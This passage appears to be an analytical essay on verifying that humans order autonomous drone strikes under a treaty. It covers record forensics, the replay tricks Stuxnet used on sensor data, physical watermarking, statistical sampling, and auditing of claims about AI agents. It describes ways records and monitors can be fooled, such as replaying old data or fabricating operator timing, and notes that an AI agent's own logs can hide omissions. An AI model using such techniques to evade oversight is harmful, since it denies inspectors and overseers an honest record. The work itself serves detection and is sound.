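A state can alter the files at its base, but not the copy on a drone that has crashed in enemy territory. Kallenborn lists flight logs, altitude data, images and video among the data investigators may recover. In the invented engagement, the most valuable find would be the drone's own log of when it committed to the shot, or a glass box showing whether a command had arrived.

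Whoever found a drone's wreck could alter its memory, and the finder would usually be the enemy, so the treaty organization would want to collect the wreck quickly and let laboratories from several countries copy the memory. Kallenborn warns that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and that investigators lack the ready reference material for them that they have for commercial models.

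He considers a specialized AI chip inconclusive, since a drone may use one to steer toward a target a person picked. But he thinks the lack of one would be strong evidence that a drone couldn't act autonomously. That may be too generous to the state, because an ordinary processor can run a small program that recognizes vehicles. He also suggests looking for intercepted orders or discussions about using autonomous weapons. An officer's message telling a unit to let its drones choose their own targets would be far more informative than a missing signal.

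Radar and satellites can show whether the physical events in a record were possible. Hanyok made this kind of check on the supposed Tonkin attack. The torpedo boats' base was about 140 nautical miles from the first radar contact, which came only two hours and 21 minutes after the supposed order. The boats would have needed to average about 60 knots, which he found was much faster than they could go.

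In the invented engagement, an outside sensor could establish when the weapon fired. If a neighbor's radar or a bystander's phone places the explosion at 14:03:21, and the missile needed 12 seconds to reach the vehicle, the weapon fired at about 14:03:09. That would reveal a weapon clock that someone had set forward by 15 seconds. Most satellite photographs can't date an event that precisely. In the MH17 case, the judges compared pictures of the launch field from 16 July with others from 20 and 21 July. The pictures showed that something had changed, but could place the change only within a four-day gap.

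A radar track may also show when the attack began. Suppose it shows the drone turning sharply toward the vehicle at 14:02:50 and holding that course until it fired. According to the record, the target image didn't reach the operator's console until 14:03:06.0, 16 seconds after the turn. The operator may have followed the vehicle on earlier video and steered the drone toward it. If so, the state should be able to produce the video and the steering commands. If it can't, the software probably chose the target first.

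## Comparing many records and reaching a finding

In the record of the invented engagement, the command follows the image by two seconds, a plausible delay for a person. If forty records from the same console all show a delay of exactly two seconds, a program probably wrote them. Even if a forger checks a record for contradictions before sealing it, an examiner can compare it with thousands of others that the forger can no longer change.

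### Reaction times and workloads

Some replies come too fast for a person to have made them. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 New Zealanders press a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Their average reaction time was 0.231 seconds, or 0.213 seconds after correcting for delays in the screen and the mouse. The researchers counted any press within 0.11 seconds as a false alarm, presumably because the person must have started to move before seeing anything.

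An operator also has to make a choice. In a companion experiment, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015, *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*) asked 1,466 people to press one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either color. The average response time rose to 0.55 seconds, and even the youngest group, aged 18 to 24, took 0.47 seconds. Judging whether a vehicle is military is much harder than recognizing a letter, so a command 0.2 seconds after the image would be strong evidence that nobody had judged that image.

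An operator who replied very quickly could still have judged the target. Someone who had followed the vehicle for ten minutes might have already decided to fire and pressed the button just as a new image arrived. The examiner would need the earlier video to find out. Delays in screens and mice make people look slower, so slow equipment is a poor explanation for a very fast reply.

Workload is easier to check because the treaty organization already holds the time and hash of every command. It can count overlapping attacks without seeing any video. If a base has six operators on duty and the organization counts nine attacks between 14:03:06 and 14:03:09, at least three of those attacks had no dedicated operator.

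A large number of drones is weaker evidence. Kallenborn notes that drones flying preprogrammed GPS routes can look like a coordinated swarm, and suggests watching whether they adapt to events. A person may have chosen every target in advance if fifty drones fly to fifty bridges. But if the drones turn together to chase a truck that has just left a garage, either many operators reacted at once or software redirected the drones.

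### Repeated delays and identical noise

People's response times also vary. In the letter experiment, one person's replies typically varied by about 0.16 seconds, or 30 percent of the average. If an operator who usually takes two seconds varied by the same proportion, the delays would typically vary by about 0.6 seconds in either direction. Forty delays between 1.95 and 2.05 seconds would therefore suggest that a timer produced them.

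A single repeated delay means little. Forty records form 780 pairs. If the console measures delays to a thousandth of a second, and the delays are spread evenly over two seconds, there are 2,000 possible values and about a one in three chance that at least one pair matches by accident. But if two records contain the same ten control movements with the same intervals between them, accident is no longer a reasonable explanation.

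An examiner can detect copied images by comparing camera noise, the small random errors in pixel brightness that differ from frame to frame. If the same errors appear in Tuesday's and Friday's records, someone has copied a frame. The examiner first has to subtract each camera's fixed pattern of slightly brighter and darker pixels, which recurs in all its genuine pictures. This pattern can also show that the footage came from a different drone.

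### Stuxnet and replayed sensor data

Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used recorded data to hide what the machines were doing. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes an early version that closed valves to raise the gas pressure and damage the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them in a loop during the attack, so that both the operators' screens and the automatic alarms received normal values.

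McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the worm waited until the plant was running steadily, which could take about 30 days, and then recorded 21 snapshots of its readings, one second apart. During the attack, it replayed them in a loop. One stage could last about two hours, long enough to repeat the loop some 340 times. An engineer who compared each reading with the one from 21 seconds earlier would have found them identical, including the noise.

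Langner shows that Stuxnet's later attack, on the speed of the centrifuges, suspended the normal control program, which left the last speeds in the controller's memory. Many accounts wrongly say that it replayed data as the earlier attack did. Any display would have shown a constant speed, as it did on a normal day. A frozen reading would be easier to spot in a drone's record because altitude and engine temperature keep changing in flight.

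Searching for repetition won't always expose a forgery, because a forger with an hour of old footage doesn't need to loop it. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) points out that an attacker can record sensor data and replay it without knowing much about the system. To detect this, engineers can add small random disturbances to a machine's controls and check that their effects appear in the sensor data. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) proposes this method in response to Stuxnet. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) applies it to a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

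For example, the weapon's glass box could turn the camera 0.05 degrees left or right, at random, 20 times in the ten seconds before a command. If the picture is 1,000 pixels wide and covers ten degrees, each turn shifts it by five pixels. Old footage would show the right sequence by chance about once in a million attempts.

This works well for a plant owner who fears an intruder. But under a treaty, the owner is the suspect, and its own software passes the instructions to the camera. That software could fake each turn by shifting old footage five pixels. The test also can't expose a false command attached to real footage. If the drone in the invented engagement fired on its own, its pictures of the vehicle are genuine and contain all 20 turns. Random disturbances are therefore most useful against a state that wants to hide what the drone saw, for example by replacing a family car with a truck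 from another day.

### Forgeries made from genuine data

In the 1990s, a machine at the Sellafield nuclear site in England measured every fuel pellet, and workers then had to measure a sample by hand. *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry* describes how some of them copied spreadsheets of earlier measurements and changed the lot and batch numbers. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the British nuclear inspectorate blamed a management failure and listed tedium and an easily manipulated computer system among the causes.

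The copied numbers had come from real pellets, so their averages and spread looked realistic. The inspectorate searched the data with statistical tests but missed a copied lot. Green Action's *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) quotes the inspectorate's explanation that its method could not detect this lot because someone had copied a large section of one spreadsheet to a different place in another. Green Action, a Japanese campaign group, had gone to court to stop use of the fuel and wanted to discredit the inspectorate, but it was quoting the inspectorate's own admission.

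The customer, Kansai Electric, had more success with a second set of data. It compared the hand measurements with the machine's measurements of all the pellets and picked out 16 lots with especially large differences. In some lots, the hand-measured sample covered a wider range of diameters than the whole lot, which shouldn't happen if both sets of measurements are accurate. Copying could have caused the differences, but so could another practice Kansai reported, in which workers turned failed pellets 90 degrees to get an acceptable reading.

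Proving that a record was copied doesn't establish why someone copied it. edie, an environmental news site, reported that the manufacturer, BNFL, admitted finding three lots with too many similarities but denied that the latest had been falsified. In another case, according to Hansard (2000), the official report of the British Parliament, BNFL said someone had accidentally deleted the results for a lot that had passed and filled the gap with an earlier lot's data. An army clerk might similarly replace a lost file with a copy after an attack that a person had really ordered. The copy would prove that the record was false, but not that the weapon had fired on its own.

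A forgery program could use the Sellafield method to imitate an operator's timing, for example by picking each delay at random from 10,000 genuine replies. The average, the spread and the occasional slow reply would match a real operator's, and no test of the delays alone would reliably distinguish the forged ones from genuine ones.

The examiner could check whether each delay matches the difficulty of the picture. In the letter experiment, people took about 0.05 seconds longer to reject a letter that shared its color or shape with the target than one that shared neither. Delays picked at random wouldn't show this difference. But the difference is small compared with the normal variation, so an examiner would need about 180 easy and 180 hard decisions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it in one operator's replies. The forger could also sort the archive by difficulty before picking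 delays.

### How many records to examine

A treaty organization can't examine every record, but it can examine a random sample. If 5 percent of records are false and examination always reveals a false one, the chance of finding no false records in a sample of *n* is 0.95 to the power *n*. For 59 records, that chance is just under 5 percent, so the organization has a just over 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

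Examination won't always reveal a false record, and a cautious state may forge fewer. If *p* is the share of false records and *d* is the share of those that examination reveals, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. This gives the following sample sizes:

| False records | False records that examination reveals | Sample for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 59 |
| 5% | Half | 119 |
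| 1% | All | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 598 |

The formula assumes a very large number of records, so a small war requires a slightly smaller sample. With 200 attacks and ten false records, examining 51 records is enough if examination always identifies a false one.

Random sampling can expose a program that forges records regularly, but it is unlikely to catch a single cover-up unless the sample is very large. If a local unit falsified one record out of 1,000, the organization would have to examine 950 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. The organization therefore also needs the power to request specific records when it has doubts, as Altmann proposes. A villager's complaint about one attack, for example, may help it find a forged record more than checking hundreds at random would.

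The state must not know which records the organization will choose. For AI data centers, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the inspector could pick blindly from hashes the other side has already supplied. The organization could choose engagement records the same way, after their hashes have left the state's control.

Checking more records produces more false alarms. An examiner who wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine records has a 45 percent chance of flagging at least one in a set of 59. A flag should lead to a closer look before anyone makes an accusation.

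### Weighing the evidence on the invented engagement

Suppose the examiner has two pieces of outside evidence about the invented engagement. A listener in a neighboring country intercepted no transmission at 14:03:08. A radar track puts the shot at 14:03:07, two seconds before the recorded shot and one second before the recorded command.

To combine them, the examiner needs a starting estimate of how many records of this kind are false. If one in ten is false, then out of 10,000 records, 1,000 would be false and 9,000 true. The one-in-ten figure is invented, like the other numbers in the calculation.

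The listener sometimes misses genuine commands, for example because of terrain or a narrow beam. If it misses 20 percent of them, 1,800 of the true records will have no intercept. A false record has a 95 percent chance of having no intercept, rather than 100 percent, because an unrelated signal may occur at the same moment. That adds 950 false records, for a total of 2,750 records without an intercept, of which about 35 percent are false.

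Now suppose a track like this one appears for half of the false records but only 5 percent of the true ones. Of the records with such a track, 475 are false and 90 are true, so the chance of fabrication rises to 84 percent.

| Evidence | False records | True records | Chance of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| No intercept at 14:03:08 | 950 | 1,800 | 35% |
| Track puts the shot at 14:03:07 | 475 | 90 | 84% |

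The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. An ally of the accused state who began at 1 percent would end at 32 percent, while an enemy who began at 50 percent would end at 98 percent. They could still agree that the evidence is 47.5 times more likely if the record is false (4.75 for the silence, times ten for the track). The treaty organization should publish that figure and explain the calculation, so that each government can apply it to its own starting estimate.

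The result also depends on the kind of forgery, because the 95 percent figure assumes that the forger added the command after the attack. If half of all forgeries came from programs that transmit a false command on time, silence would be weaker evidence, and the chance of fabrication would be 24 percent after the first piece of evidence and 76 percent after the second.

### A clock error that explains both findings

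A more serious flaw is that the calculation multiplies the two pieces of evidence as if they were independent, when one innocent mistake could explain both. If the state's clocks were running two seconds fast, the command really left at 14:03:06.0 and the weapon fired at 14:03:07.0. The radar track would then be right, and the listener would have heard nothing at 14:03:08 because the command had gone out two seconds earlier.

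Two separate clocks rarely drift by the same amount, but the console and the weapon may have taken their time from the same faulty server. If fast clocks are the only innocent explanation for the track, silence at 14:03:08 is just as likely for a true record as for a false one. Only the track then counts against the state, and the chance of fabrication falls from 84 to 53 percent.

The examiner should next ask the listener about 14:03:06. If the listener recorded a signal then, the chance of fabrication drops to about 6 percent, assuming the same rates of missed and unrelated signals as before. If the listener recorded no signal then either, the chance returns to 84 percent.

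Other records from the same day would help even more. Suppose the listener matched 30 other commands from that console. If all of them went out two seconds before their recorded times, the clock was almost certainly wrong. If they went out within a tenth of a second of those times, the state has to explain why its clocks failed for only one attack. The organization's checks of the clocks in the glass boxes could also settle the question.

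The error may instead be in the neighboring country's records. If that country ran its receiver and its radar from one clock that was two seconds slow, it would have logged a command sent at 14:03:08 as 14:03:06 and a shot fired at 14:03:09 as 14:03:07. The examiner would see the same evidence either way. A third clock, perhaps in a bystander's phone that recorded the explosion, could show whose time was right.

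### Contradicted, supported or undecidable

A probability is not yet a finding. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, propose three verdicts for claims such as a company's statement that a person approves every email its AI agent sends. Before looking at any evidence, the parties have to agree on the exact rule, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and how to decide. The verdict is then one of the following:

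- **Contradicted**, if the records establish that at least one authenticated action broke the rule.
- **Supported**, if there is evidence that the records cover every action and each one followed the rule.
- **Undecidable** in all other cases, in which the auditor names the missing record.

Under a treaty, the claim might be that a human ordered all 1,000 attacks by a state's drones in November. One proven exception would refute it, even if the other 999 attacks were lawful and half of their records were missing. For example, the claim is contradicted if a glass box that the state can't alter registered a shot, but the box's complete list of incoming commands has none for that attack. The list has to be complete, because otherwise the box may have received the command and lost the entry.

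Supporting the claim is much harder. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories of the invented engagement. In one, an operator pressed the button at 14:03:08.0. In the other, a program inserted the command. If the state wrote all the records, they can be identical in both histories, and an examiner who reads only those records has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if a program inserted the command, and "contradicted" would be wrong if the operator pressed the button, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable."

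Hashes and signatures protect only what the state chose to record, so they don't change this. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment that planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs kept by an AI agent's own software. A chain of hashes over those logs revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

A finding of "supported" therefore requires records that the accused doesn't write. The proof assumes that outside records are accurate and that an approval from someone's account came from that person. That is reasonable for an office with a separate computer for approvals, but optimistic for an army, which can order a soldier to press a button or register a second fingerprint in the soldier's name. Outsiders can record shots and radio signals, but none records a person's decision to fire, so that finding may be impossible for a rule about human commands unless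 the treaty organization controls equipment at the console.

Zhao and colleagues do not address sampling, and their definition of support covers every action. Under that definition, the claim would remain undecidable even if 59 randomly chosen records all passed. The organization could still say more about the state's conduct than "undecidable" by reporting that it would probably have found a false record if the state had forged 5 percent of all the records and the examination were reliable.

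The hypothetical engagement can't be decided yet, whether the chance of fabrication is 53 or 84 percent. The listener's log for 14:03:06 and an independent check of the state's clocks are still missing.

### False accusations and the standard of proof

A falsely accused state could face sanctions and might leave the treaty. The state's enemies would also have a reason to plant evidence, for example by sending false satellite time to its consoles. If the organization accused a state whenever the chance of fabrication was 84 percent, about 16 of every 100 accusations would be wrong, even if its estimates were accurate.

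The right threshold depends on how much worse a false accusation is than a missed violation. If it is nine times worse, accusing a state makes sense only when the probability of a violation is above 90 percent, since 9/(9+1) is 0.9. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which is roughly the "more likely than not" standard that many civil courts use. The invented engagement would meet that standard at 53 percent, even though one check of the listener's log might clear the state. A treaty should require stronger evidence than that for a public accusation, including at least one finding that doesn't depend on the same clock or the same government as the others.

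Asking for more information requires much less evidence. Baker and colleagues list steps an inspector could take after an ambiguous finding about AI data centers. The inspector could request clarification, then examine the suspicious site more closely and, if necessary, use more intrusive methods. In the invented engagement, the organization could first ask the state for its clock logs, then request every record from that console for the same week, and then ask to interview the operator.

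They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state can't break the rules through a series of violations that are each too ambiguous to punish. This would deter some cheating, but it would also punish honest states whose clocks had failed. It seems fairer to respond to repeated ambiguity with more inspections, which would still discourage cheating but do less harm to honest states.

The hardest case is a state that says it has lost the record. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Zhao and colleagues warn that a command missing from the surviving records may still have existed, and would report a lost log as a separate failure. Reporting the loss separately is safer for an honest army whose base has burned down. But if losing a record carries no penalty, a dishonest army will lose the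 records that the organization asks for. A treaty could make the loss itself a violation, with a penalty that rises each time, so that inspectors would not have to determine who or what fired the weapon.
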